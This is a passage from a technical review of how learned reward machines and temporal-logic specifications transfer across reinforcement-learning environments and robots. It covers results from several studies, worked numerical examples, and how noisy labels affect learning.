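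The table shows the results for the harder tasks. All three agents receive a description of each task, including the locations of passengers and walls. The second and third also get the machine's shaped rewards. In addition, the second gets the labels that are currently true, and the third gets the labels to aim for next.

| New tasks | Measure | Description only | With present labels | With next labels |
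|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking passengers to and from new places | Jumpstart | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| | Time to threshold | 97% | 38% | 22% |
| | Transfer ratio | −1.00 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Taking passengers across new maps | Jumpstart | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| | Time to threshold | 86% | 38% | 29% |
| | Transfer ratio | −0.94 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Visiting places in a new order | Jumpstart | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
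| | Time to threshold | 98% | 98% | 33% |
| | Transfer ratio | 0.00 | −0.87 | 0.69 |

On the passenger tasks, both agents with a machine did much better than the agent without one, but for new orders only the agent with the next labels did. The agents with a machine also had more information, because someone had given them the correct machine for every new task. The transfer ratio measures the contribution of earlier training more fairly, because it compares two agents that both have a machine. For the agent with the next labels, the ratio is only 0.14 (standard deviation 0.09) and 0.06 (standard deviation 0.19) on the passenger tasks, so the benefit was small and, on new maps, uncertain. The benefit for new orders is clearer. In the simplest test, reaching a single destination in a new place, the agent with only the description had the best jumpstart, at 0.28 compared with 0.05 for the agent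 with the next labels.

The experiments also show that the more layouts a machine fits, the less information it gives an agent about how to act in any one of them. In the passenger tasks, many different tasks shared the same machine. When Azran and colleagues removed the separate description, the agent's jumpstart for new passenger locations fell to 0.00, because the machine alone didn't specify where the passengers were. When the order changed, each task had its own machine, and the agent's jumpstart was 0.75 without the description, which was higher than with it.

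### Reusing the policies for each stage

If the machine stays the same, an agent may still save time by keeping what it learned for some of the stages. Xu's algorithm does this within a single task. Each time it infers a new machine, it looks for states equivalent to those in the previous machine and copies their value functions instead of learning them from scratch.

The group compared this with two baselines over ten runs: ordinary Q-learning with a record of which labels had already occurred, and a hierarchical method that treats reaching each label as a subtask.

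| Environment | Xu's method reaches the best policy within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a street map | 100,000 steps | Near zero after 2 million steps |
| Office, four tasks | 150,000 steps | 60% of the best reward after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid, four tasks | 400,000 steps | 50% of the best reward after 600,000 steps |

The gains are large, but neither baseline learns a reward machine, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from copying value functions. Nearly all of it may have come from the machine itself. Xu and colleagues mention transfer between different tasks only as a possible next step.

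Value functions depend on later stages, as the mail room example showed. Toro Icarte's group also tried a method that avoids this by training a separate policy for each transition, with a bonus for triggering that transition as soon as possible. A policy for fetching coffee doesn't depend on where the coffee goes afterwards, so it is easier to reuse.

However, such a policy is short-sighted, so the policies that are easiest to reuse aren't always the best. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office environment, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. When a simulated Half-Cheetah had to run back and forth between two points, it completed about six laps per episode with separate policies and about nine with value functions that cover the whole task. With the value functions, it learned to slow down before each turn, whereas with the separate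 policies it ran past the turning point at full speed. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that they don't know how to train a single policy that works with unseen reward machines, although they had managed something similar for temporal-logic formulas.

*FORM* tests reuse in a changed environment most directly. The agent learns reward machines by exploring, and these machines can contain conditions such as "every yellow checkpoint visited". An ordinary reward machine for visiting n checkpoints in any order needs 2ⁿ working states to track which ones the agent has visited, so six checkpoints require 64. The *FORM* machine needs two working states for any number of checkpoints, one for visiting them and one for going on to the goal.

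Such a machine is also quicker to learn. For two checkpoints, *FORM* took 1.0 second for the final inference, compared with 16.3 seconds for an earlier method that names each checkpoint separately. On a longer task, *FORM* took 12.8 seconds and the earlier method hit its one-hour limit.

The agent still has to tell the 64 cases apart, because it needs to know which checkpoints it has visited. *FORM* therefore adds one true-or-false entry per checkpoint to the input of the policy for that stage. Adding checkpoints doesn't change the machine, but it gives the policy more to learn.

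Each machine state has its own policy. When the researchers raised the number of yellow checkpoints from two to four and then six, they kept the policy for reaching the goal and retrained only the policy for visiting checkpoints, starting from its previous version. Over 12 runs, this was much faster than learning the machine and both policies from scratch.

In the first, they kept the old machine but retrained both policies, again starting from the old ones. The speed-up over learning from scratch was still decent with four checkpoints but only marginal with six. Most of the gain at six therefore came from not retraining the goal policy. That worked because the goal was still in the same corner and the researchers knew in advance which policy needed retraining. The old machine itself probably saved little time, since the agent had needed only three rounds of policy training to learn it.

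In the second test, the agent had one policy for the whole machine instead of one per state. The agent failed in the new environments, even though the transferred machine was correct there. A correct machine is evidently not enough if the agent can't separate the behaviour that still works from the rest.

### The missing comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

None of these studies compares a learned machine with a reward learned through IRL from the same demonstrations. Camacho's group had demonstrations, but its baselines received the true reward for finishing the task. The agents in *FORM* and in the studies by Xu and colleagues and Azran and colleagues learned from rewards, without demonstrations. These results show that machines help agents that already have a reward signal and reliable labels, but not that learning a machine from a demonstrator works better than learning a scalar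 reward.

Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, come closest to combining a task specification with learned rewards. An engineer writes the stages and transitions of a reward machine, and an algorithm infers the reward values from a few demonstrations. In their main example, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up an object. With an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked values, the agent achieved nothing in five million steps. It did better when the machine could also count events such as opening a door, and best with the values inferred from demonstrations.

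This shows that a machine with the right stages is of little use if its numerical values are wrong. Zhou and Li also found that a machine fitted in one configuration of a task generalised well to others. But a person wrote that machine's structure, so the result can't show that a structure learned from demonstrations transfers better than an IRL reward.

Other work has reused learned rewards across layouts in MiniGrid, the collection of grid tasks that Zhou and Li used. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) learns a reward in the form of a short program, for instance from ten demonstrations in an eight-by-eight room, and then uses such programs to train agents in larger environments. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) learns an ordinary state-only reward on a few fixed levels, then uses it to train new agents on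 randomly generated levels. So a reward does not need to be structured to be reused in a new layout.

A direct comparison between reward machines and IRL should now be possible, because both can be learned from roughly the same information. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to infer a reward machine from a demonstrator's states and policy, without observing rewards or labels. A fair test would also have to give the IRL reward some memory, since a reward based on position alone would fail the coffee task even on the original floor.

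If both methods had the same labels and enough memory, the IRL reward might do about as well as the reward machine on a new floor plan. The machine would probably have a clearer advantage when one stage of the task changes. Someone could replace *coffee* with *tea* in a single transition and keep the value function for delivery, whereas a reward stored in a neural network has no separate part for that stage.

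## Do temporal-logic specifications carry over to new environments and robots?

A reward machine works well only if its reward values are right. A temporal-logic formula has no such values, since each run either satisfies it or doesn't. Researchers argue that this should help with transfer because nobody has to retune a formula when the environment changes, and anyone can join two formulas with "and" without weighting them.

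According to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), people can write a robot's formula, either in logic or in ordinary language that a program translates, or an algorithm can learn it from examples of good behaviour. The most successful transfer experiments used formulas that people wrote, so they are weak evidence about whether formulas learned from demonstrations transfer.

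### A penalty that works in only some environments

Littman and colleagues illustrate the retuning problem with an agent that can reach a goal in two ways. The direct way bumps into a table for one step and then reaches the goal. The careful way touches nothing, except that with probability p the agent slips and gets stuck against a wall for ever. The agent should maximise its chance of reaching the goal without touching anything, so it should choose the careful way whenever p is below 1, because the direct way always touches the table.

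Now suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for every step in contact with the table or the wall, with γ = 0.8. The returns are

direct way: 0.64 − 0.8r,

careful way: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr,

where the 4 comes from adding up 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on. The careful way is better only if r(0.8 − 4p) is greater than 0.64p.

| Slip probability p | Penalty r must exceed |
|---|---|
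| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no penalty works |

When p is 0.2 or higher, the careful way causes at least as much expected contact as the direct way, so raising the penalty no longer helps. Massiani's theorem that a large enough finite penalty always exists doesn't apply here, because it covers only deterministic systems in which the agent can avoid failure altogether. Under the formula ¬contact U goal, the careful way is still better for every p below 1.

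A reward that depends on the agent's history could do the same. Suppose the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal only if it has touched nothing so far, and there is no penalty. The direct way is then worth 0 and the careful way 0.64(1 − p), so the agent chooses correctly in all these environments. A reward machine that ends the run at the first contact would produce this reward. Littman and colleagues attribute the formula's success to the memory it adds to the agent's state. Their example is therefore an argument against rewards that depend only on the present state, not against rewards in general.

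With ordinary temporal logic, an agent that has to learn the dynamics also can't be sure of coming close to the best policy. Suppose the formula is □good, which requires the agent to stay in a good state forever. One action keeps it there for certain, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step. In the long run, the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but no fixed number of trials is enough to tell such actions apart reliably.

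For this reason, Littman and colleagues let each operator expire with a small fixed probability at every step. "Always good" counts as satisfied if it expires before anything goes wrong. With an expiry probability of 0.1, an action that loses the good state once in 1,000 steps has about a 99% chance of satisfying the formula, so small errors in the estimated dynamics change the result only slightly.

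However, someone has to choose the expiry probability, and this brings back some of the dependence on the environment. The agent fails if "eventually" expires before it reaches the goal, so long routes become less attractive. Suppose a risky route takes 10 steps and fails half the time because the agent touches something, while a safe route takes 20 steps. With an expiry probability of 0.1 per step, the risky route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17%, and the safe one with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the agent takes the risky route. In a building half the size, the routes take 5 and 10 steps and succeed with probabilities of 30% and 35%, so with the same formula the agent takes the safe one.

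Littman and colleagues tested one hand-written formula on two small grids of coloured cells. The formula required the agent to reach a red cell without touching blue, and then reach a green cell. In one grid, blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. The best policy went round the wall to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because the ban on blue applied only until the agent reached red. The researchers computed a new policy for each grid, so the example shows that the formula kept its meaning, but not that it saved any training.

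### Joining requirements with "and"

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the argument about combining tasks. Suppose a robot learns one reward from someone who delivers coffee and another from someone who avoids wet floors. The delivery reward is 1 when the coffee arrives, and the other is −0.3 for each step onto a wet tile. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot can take either a four-move route whose second move lands on a wet tile or a dry ten-move route.

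| Way of combining | Short route | Dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Double the wet-floor reward, then add | 0.73 − 0.54 = 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Join two formulas with "and" | 0 | 1 |

The robot steps on a wet tile in the first case but not in the second. The demonstrations don't determine the scale of either reward, so they can't establish which behavior is right. A temporal-logic formula has the value 1 for a run that satisfies it and 0 for any other run, and "and" takes the lower of the two values. A formula that requires both delivering the package and avoiding wet tiles therefore has the value 0 for any run that touches a wet tile, however fast the delivery.

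This protection applies to single runs but not to probabilities. Suppose one policy always delivers the coffee but steps on a wet tile in 10% of runs, and another never touches a wet tile but fails to deliver in 15% of runs. They satisfy the joint formula with probabilities of 90% and 85%, so the robot chooses the first policy, even though it sometimes breaks the safety rule. A separate constraint with its own threshold would prevent this. If every route is wet, every route scores 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer a route with one wet tile to a route with twenty.

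A true-or-false formula also can't directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest restating the goal as winning a race. If the runner has some chance of losing at each step, it has to hurry to maximise its probability of winning.

### Learning a formula from demonstrations

The algorithm scores each candidate formula by comparing how often the demonstrations satisfy it with how often random actions would. If all the demonstrations satisfy the formula and random actions do so with probability q, each demonstration adds ln(1/q) to its score. This is about 0.1 per demonstration for a formula that random actions satisfy 90% of the time, and 4.6 for one they satisfy 1% of the time. The algorithm therefore favors the strictest formula that fits the demonstrations, which could make it forbid too much if the candidates included very strict ones.

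In the experiment, the robot already had a hand-written formula for reaching a charging tile without touching lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that after stepping in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it charges. The algorithm picked the correct rule from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, computing the random-action probability for only 172 of them.

The researchers then combined the learned rule with the old formula. They argue that an agent satisfying both must do both tasks, even after the removal of the charging tile that had sent the IRL agent into the lava. This is true by definition, and they do not report training an agent on the changed grid. The comparison with IRL is also uneven, because IRL had to infer the lava rule from demonstrations, while programmers gave that rule to the robot with the formula.

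Later methods made the search more practical. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a standard form of IRL to estimate how probable each formula is, and its running time no longer grows exponentially with episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) identifies tasks, represented as finite-state machines, from only one or two demonstrations.

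*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) instead restricts the form of the formula. A formula may contain only conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must eventually complete, and orderings such as ¬bowl U plate, which means the plate must come before the bowl. The method returns a probability for each formula. Roughly speaking, each demonstration that satisfies a formula doubles the formula's likelihood for every clause in it, so the method also favours strict formulas. One demonstration that breaks a formula cancels about four that satisfy it.

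The group tested this on 71 demonstrations by six people who set a dinner table with up to eight pieces. The true rules were to keep the hands away from a centrepiece, to put out all the required pieces, and to place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. Of all the clauses that appeared in either the inferred formula or the true one, over 90% appeared in both. But under one of two sets of prior assumptions, the most probable formula also required the fork before the spoon. People happened to follow that order in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, and by the rule above, the four exceptions offset only about 16 of those.

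The group also simulated an agent that visited points of interest while avoiding threats, whose positions changed in every demonstration. When the order of visits was partly fixed, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. Both experiments measured how well the method recovers a formula, but no robot used the inferred formula in a new setting.

### Cheaper paths as counterexamples

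*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) builds on Chou's method of identifying unsafe cells from more efficient routes that the demonstrator didn't take. It extends this reasoning to whole temporal-logic formulas. The demonstrator doesn't need to be optimal, only reasonably efficient.

1. Find the shortest formula that the demonstrations satisfy and under which they are at least locally optimal.
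2. Search for a path that also satisfies this formula but is clearly cheaper than a demonstration.
3. If there is one, the formula must be missing a rule. Require the next formula to exclude this path, and start again.

If the search always finds a lower-cost path when one exists, and the true formula is among the candidates, the algorithm is guaranteed to find a formula that explains all the demonstrations.

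Chou and colleagues showed in one experiment how a second environment can reveal a missing rule. A simulated robot had to fetch a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the algorithm learned everything except that the coffee must come before the goal, because the best path on that map was the same with or without this rule. On another map, the demonstrator doubled back to get the coffee before going to the goal. Given both demonstrations, the algorithm found a better path that visited the goal first, so it ruled out the incomplete formula and arrived at the correct one. The researchers then used this formula to plan a path on a new map.

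The learned formula did transfer to a new environment, but this is a single example with no learned reward for comparison. The algorithm was also given the locations of the mug, machine, goal and obstacles on every map. It learned and carried over the order of the stages and the requirement to avoid obstacles. Demonstrations under several dynamics help IRL in much the same way, by ruling out explanations that fit only one setting.

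The method also worked on more complicated robots. A person in virtual reality twice demonstrated a task in which a seven-jointed arm pressed a tap's button, grasped a cup and carried it to a customer, keeping it level. The algorithm rejected two formulas that allowed the arm to grasp the cup before pressing the button, then found the correct formula. It also left out a second cup and a hand-off area that both demonstrations had passed through, since crossing that area took the demonstrator no extra effort.

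The human demonstrations were far from optimal, so the researchers allowed for costs up to 70% above the best possible. A path then counts as a counterexample only if its cost is less than 1/1.7, or about 59%, of the demonstration's. This test can't detect a rule if breaking it would save less than about 41% of the demonstration's cost, so the learner finds fewer rules when the demonstrations are worse.

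In another experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three areas around a building without hitting it. The algorithm had to learn both the formula and where these areas were. After one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the areas. With two demonstrations it found the correct formula, and with four it also recovered the exact areas and the demonstrator's cost function. The researchers used the results to plan for new starting points and goals. The learned areas are coordinates, so they would be useless at another building.

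### Navigation, wiping and peg insertion

*ILCL*, by Cho and colleagues, has the broadest test of how learned formulas transfer. Its method uses Kim's game with formulas instead of cost functions. In each round, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and that the earlier agents violate as often as possible. The agent's input includes its progress through the formula, much as an agent with a reward machine receives the machine's state. At the end, the method keeps the formula whose agent acts most like the demonstrator.

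The labels are inequalities, and the algorithm also has to learn their thresholds. For example, a true rule in one navigation task was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions, and the algorithm learned a threshold of 0.205.

| Task | Rule | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 demonstrations | Area 1.5 times larger, different regions |
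| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 demonstrations | Area 1.5 times larger, different regions |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and touch nothing elsewhere | 100 demonstrations | Wavy surfaces |
| Peg insertion | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts, and against the gripper until it is in | 100 demonstrations, hole tilted by up to 10° | Hole tilted by 45° or 90° either way |

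In the source environments, ILCL broke the true rules less often than all five baselines and earned rewards close to the demonstrator's. On the first navigation rule, its violation rate was at most 32.5%, while the best baseline's was at least 65%. One IRL baseline broke the wiping rule in only 21% of runs, but earned little reward. Some constraint learners earned more than the demonstrator on wiping and peg insertion because they did not follow the rule.

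In the target environments, ILCL again did best but still broke the rule in 63.3% of peg runs. Either the learned formula was wrong or the new agent failed to obey it. To find out which, the researchers took one learned formula per task, kept only the runs that satisfied it, and checked those runs against the true rule.

| Task | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward (demonstrator = 1) |
|---|---|---|
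| Navigation 1 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg insertion | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The learned peg formula was thus fairly accurate, and most of the violations probably came from agents that didn't obey it. Cho and colleagues blame the multiplier, which turns a strict rule into a cost that a high reward can outweigh. In practice, transfer depends on the training algorithm as well as the formula. (The 63.3% is an average over several learned formulas, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

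The designers solved part of the transfer problem when they chose what to measure. In the navigation tasks, the agent receives its distance from the nearest region of each colour, so a rule about red regions still makes sense wherever they are. For peg insertion, the measurements are the positions of the gripper and peg relative to the hole. Tilting the hole hardly changes these numbers, although it changes the direction of gravity relative to the hole, and therefore which movements work. The baselines had the same measurements, so this choice doesn't explain ILCL's advantage.

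The group also applied a formula learned in simulation to a real Panda arm. The arm inserted a peg into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90° while keeping it in stable contact, but needed four hours of new training for each hole. The researchers show successful insertions but don't report how many attempts failed.

### Reusing skills once the formula is known

An agent given a correct formula still has to learn how to satisfy it. In *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), an agent trains on a set of hand-written formulas and then tries to satisfy new ones without further training. The algorithm splits the trained policies into pieces and records which conditions stay true while each piece runs and which become true when it ends. When given a new formula, the algorithm converts it into a reward machine and searches for a chain of pieces that leads through it.

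The record of what happens along the way matters for safety. Suppose an agent has learned to collect an axe and to collect wood, and its new task is to collect wood without touching any before it has the axe. The old policy for collecting the axe may pass through a cell with wood in it, so running the two policies in order could break the rule. LTL-Transfer finds that none of the learned policies guarantees getting the axe without touching wood, so it does not start the task.

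After training on 50 formulas, the agent satisfied over 90% of 500 new ones on 19×19 grids and never broke a safety rule. It did almost perfectly on tasks where it could still correct a wrong order later, and less well on tasks where a single early visit caused failure. Another method, trained on the same 50 formulas but using a neural network to represent them, broke safety rules about as often as an agent acting at random.

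Liu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household divided into 25 cells. The robot learned in simulation to take a book to one desk and a bottle of juice to another. Using what it had learned from these two tasks, it could carry out eight new ones, such as taking both items to the same desk. It correctly did not attempt two others for which it lacked a safe skill.

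These results show impressive reuse of skills, but the formulas were given and the map stayed the same. The algorithm estimates how reliable each piece is by trying it from every cell of that map, so a new building would require new training. The experiments show transfer to new formulas in a familiar environment, whereas Littman and colleagues claimed that the same formula carries over to new environments.

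*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) changes the layout between its source and target tasks by moving a green area and a yellow area on a nine-by-nine grid. In both tasks, a robot has to reach the green area, stay there for a required time and then reach the yellow area within a time limit. The required stay is four time units in the source and five in the target. The robot knows none of this at first. It explores for 10,000 episodes in each task, and the algorithm infers a formula that separates successful episodes from failed ones. Only 46 episodes succeeded in the source and 19 in the target.

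The algorithm keeps the sequence of "eventually" and "always" from the source formula and fits new areas and times to the target data. If the new formula separates the target episodes well enough, the algorithm also copies the value function. For example, a position two cells to the left of the new green area starts with the values learned two cells to the left of the old one. Tracking progress through the formula cut the training data needed for the target task by up to a factor of ten, and copying the values cut it by up to another factor of ten. The savings depended on how similar the tasks were.

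Despite the paper's title, only the outline of a formula and a value function transfer. The formula's areas and times come from the target. The formulas are learned from the robot's own successes and failures, not from demonstrations.

Demonstrations and hand-written formulas can also be combined. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, let a person demonstrate pouring with a PR-2 robot and then add a rule, such as not tipping the cup until it is near the bowl. Training penalises both departures from the demonstration and the degree to which the movement breaks the rule. So that the rule also holds for new object positions, the algorithm repeatedly searches for small changes to the scene that would make the robot break the rule, and trains on those. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026),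 the robot learns individual behaviours from labelled demonstrations and receives the formula only when it is time to act. Neither approach has to infer the formula from demonstrations.

### One formula on two robots

None of the Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah, Chou or Cho groups ran the same learned formula on two different physical robots. Chou's group learned separate formulas for an arm and a quadrotor, which did different tasks. Cho's peg insertion comes closest, since the formula moved from a simulated gripper to a real arm, but both grippers had two parallel jaws, so this is only weak evidence about transfer to new bodies. Spot's formulas were hand-written, and its built-in software turned moves between grid cells into leg and arm movements.

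In theory, a formula whose labels describe only the surroundings should work for any robot that can carry out the task. Learned thresholds are less certain to carry over, because they may include the demonstrator's stopping distance, as the constraint learned from the lorry does.

The order of events can depend on the body too. A one-armed robot carrying a cup has to put it down before opening a door. Shah's method doesn't model what the robot can do, so it would probably learn this order as a rule, and a two-armed robot with the same formula would put the cup down unnecessarily. Nothing would lead the methods of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Chou to add the rule, because random actions and more efficient paths on a one-armed robot follow the same order. But if the owner does want the cup put down first, in case it spills, these two methods would miss the rule, and the two-armed robot might carry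 the cup through the door. A demonstration by a two-armed robot would show whether the owner wants this order.

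## When does a learned specification describe only the place where it was demonstrated?

A learner can mistake an order imposed by a room's layout, or by a robot having only one arm, for a requirement of the task. A specification can also describe the task correctly and still fail in a new building because the labels it depends on are wrong there. More varied demonstrations can correct the first fault, but the second requires better detectors.

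### An order that came from the furniture

Suppose a kitchen robot starts at the table with a dirty plate and a clean cup, and has to leave the plate at the sink and the cup on the shelf, in either order. The sink is between the table and the shelf, so every demonstrator stops there first. The learner receives two labels, *sink* and *shelf*, each true for one step when the robot makes that stop. The learner therefore sees every demonstration as "sink, shelf", which fits at least three descriptions of the task.

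| Description | Formula | Symbols in the formula | Working states in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the shelf | ◇shelf | 2 | 1 |
| Stop at the sink, then at the shelf | ◇(sink ∧ ◇shelf) | 5 | 2 |
| Make both stops in either order (correct) | ◇sink ∧ ◇shelf | 5 | 3 |

If the learner picks the second description and the owner moves to a kitchen where the shelf comes first, the robot will carry the cup past the shelf to the sink and then back.

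More demonstrations in the old kitchen make the accidental order look more like a rule. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compares the demonstrations with random behaviour. If 80% of the random runs that make both stops also satisfy the fixed order, each demonstration favours the fixed order over the correct description by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. After 20 demonstrations, the factor is about 87.

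If the method requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula, a single demonstration that stops at the shelf first would remove the false rule. The owner could record one in another kitchen or start the robot beside the shelf. If the method tolerates exceptions, one demonstration may not be enough. In the dinner-table method of Shah, Kamath and colleagues, a demonstration that breaks a formula cancels about four that satisfy it, so the owner would need more than five demonstrations from elsewhere to outweigh 20 from the old kitchen.

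### Why the smallest description may not help

A common way to avoid false rules is to prefer the smallest description that fits. In the kitchen, both the shortest formula and the smallest machine leave out the sink. Formula length doesn't distinguish between the other two descriptions, and choosing the smaller machine gives the wrong one, because tracking a fixed order takes less memory than tracking a free one.

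Even with a second demonstration that stops at the shelf first, the smallest machine that fits both demonstrations is wrong. It needs only two working states to count any two stops, so it would reward a robot for stopping at the sink twice. To rule it out, the learner would need a demonstration in which the robot stops at the sink twice and then still goes to the shelf.

Preferring small descriptions works better when the learner also has examples of failure. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) defines the target as the smallest formula that every positive example satisfies and every negative example violates. Demonstrations supply only positive examples, so *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) adds a second preference, language minimality, for descriptions that accept few sequences of labels. This makes the learner less likely to choose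 ◇shelf, but it also favours the fixed order over the correct description, because the fixed order accepts fewer sequences.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* discusses another remedy for machines that leave out a necessary stop. The learner generates sequences that its current machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and treats them as negative examples. If nobody can reach the shelf without stopping at the sink, "shelf without sink" is such a sequence, and using it as a negative example would put the sink back into the machine. This would happen even if the owner didn't care about the sink, because the layout of the source building rules out the sequence whatever the owner wants.

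### Asking for the right demonstration

Shehab and colleagues let the learner choose what to ask. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two histories, their algorithm infers that those histories must have led to different machine states. A solver then looks for every combination of machine and labels consistent with these differences.

In one test, a robot on a four-by-four grid had to go back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding four other cells. More than 150,000 candidate machines were consistent with the demonstrator's behavior after histories of three steps. The algorithm sampled these candidates and searched for pairs of longer histories that would split the sample in half, then checked whether the demonstrator acted differently after the two histories in each pair. With a sample of 100 candidates and 250 pairs per step of added length,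 it recovered the true machine in all 15 trials, except for the names of states and labels. In a second task, patrolling four rooms in order, it succeeded in 96.6% of 30 trials, while randomly chosen pairs still left 378 candidates on average.

In the kitchen, this learner would benefit from data on what the demonstrator does after stopping at the shelf first. If the demonstrator then goes to the sink and ends there, the fixed order is wrong.

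The method needs the demonstrator's action probabilities after any history it queries, which a person could hardly supply. The machine for patrolling four rooms might well describe the same job in another building, but its labels would be useless there because they are just groups of grid cells. When the researchers tried rooms with irregular shapes, they relearned both the labels and the machine from scratch.

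### Labels taken from video

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, infer both the labels and the reward machine from videos of a simulated robot arm moving blocks. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups frames with similar numbers. Completed subgoals appear in the demonstrations more often than other situations, so each dense group becomes a label. A label is true when the current image is close enough to its group's most typical frame. The order in which the demonstrations pass through the groups gives the machine's transitions.

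The machine contains only the orders that the demonstrations show. Stacking three blocks took one demonstration because there is only one valid order. Placing three blocks at separate locations took six, one for each order, and the number would grow quickly with more blocks. If the videos left out a valid order, the machine could wrongly forbid it. The researchers avoided this by writing a program to demonstrate all the variations.

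The inferred machine was correct for all five tasks. Over ten runs, agents using it learned about as well on most tasks as agents using a hand-written machine whose labels used the exact block positions, but on stacking three blocks the hand-written machine led to a higher reward. With the inferred labels, a correctly placed block sometimes didn't match the stored image, and the machine then stayed in the same state until the episode ended.

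Baert and colleagues tuned the matching threshold separately for each task and tested every machine in the scene where they had learned it. They set the labels by comparing images of the whole tabletop, so a new tablecloth or camera angle might prevent a label from becoming true, even if the machine still described the task correctly.

### How small labelling errors add up

A machine's memory makes it sensitive to false labels. In the coffee task, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ the first time *coffee* is true, and never moves back. If the detector wrongly reports coffee with probability e on each step, the probability of at least one false report in n steps is

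1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Steps before the robot reaches the coffee | e = 0.1% | e = 1% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

After a false report, the robot goes to the office empty-handed and still collects the reward. Formulas are also vulnerable to false reports. If *wet* is falsely reported on 1% of steps, 63% of dry 100-step runs would count as violations of □¬wet ("never wet"). Under a soft constraint on the average cost per step, the same errors would add only about 0.01 to that average.

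In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured this effect on an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured shapes. The agent had to visit all six, visiting red before blue and blue before green. The researchers flipped each label at random and trained agents with the correct machine, in five runs per setting.

| Labels flipped | Episodes in which the machine entered a wrong state | Success, labels taken at face value | Success, tracking probabilities |
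|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

For n = 30, the formula above gives 14%, 45% and 79%, close to the measured values in the second column. An episode therefore had roughly 30 chances for a harmful error.

The agents in the last column keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. They also use facts about the setting, such as that every object has both a colour and a shape. If the detector reports red but no shape, the report is probably false. In a worked example, the agent remains 94% sure that it hasn't reached a red object. Without such facts, tracking probabilities worked worse than treating the labels as correct, and no agent succeeded once 2% of the labels were wrong.

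This protection may be hard to transfer to a new building, because it depends on knowing the detector's error rates. When 5% of the labels were wrong and the agent assumed 10%, the success rate fell from 52% to zero. Assuming half the true rate did no harm.

### Learning a machine from unreliable labels

Those agents started with the correct machine. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the agent has to learn the machine too, by exploring. It always knows whether an episode succeeded, but not which events really happened.

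Even good sensors leave a lot of doubt about rare events. In the office example, two of 108 cells have coffee. If a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports coffee, the probability that the robot is really at the coffee machine is only

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 65%.

The way the agent updates its probabilities can also make it overconfident. If it stays in that cell for two more steps and the sensor keeps reporting coffee, its belief that it has the coffee rises to 96%, although readings from the same cell may repeat the same mistake.

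The algorithm samples many sequences of events that could have produced the sensor readings, then looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. The experiments used sensors whose reports were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. For the coffee sensor, 80% means an error on only about 0.5% of steps. With one noisy sensor, or two in the task of fetching coffee and mail, the learned machines usually did about as well as hand-written ones. A method that treated the labels as correct did much worse under noise.

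At the 80% level, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and far worse with five. The algorithm needs successful episodes with correct labels, and each additional stop makes these rarer. If each stop depends on one report that is right 80% of the time, 51% of successful three-stop episodes have correct labels, but only 33% of five-stop ones do.

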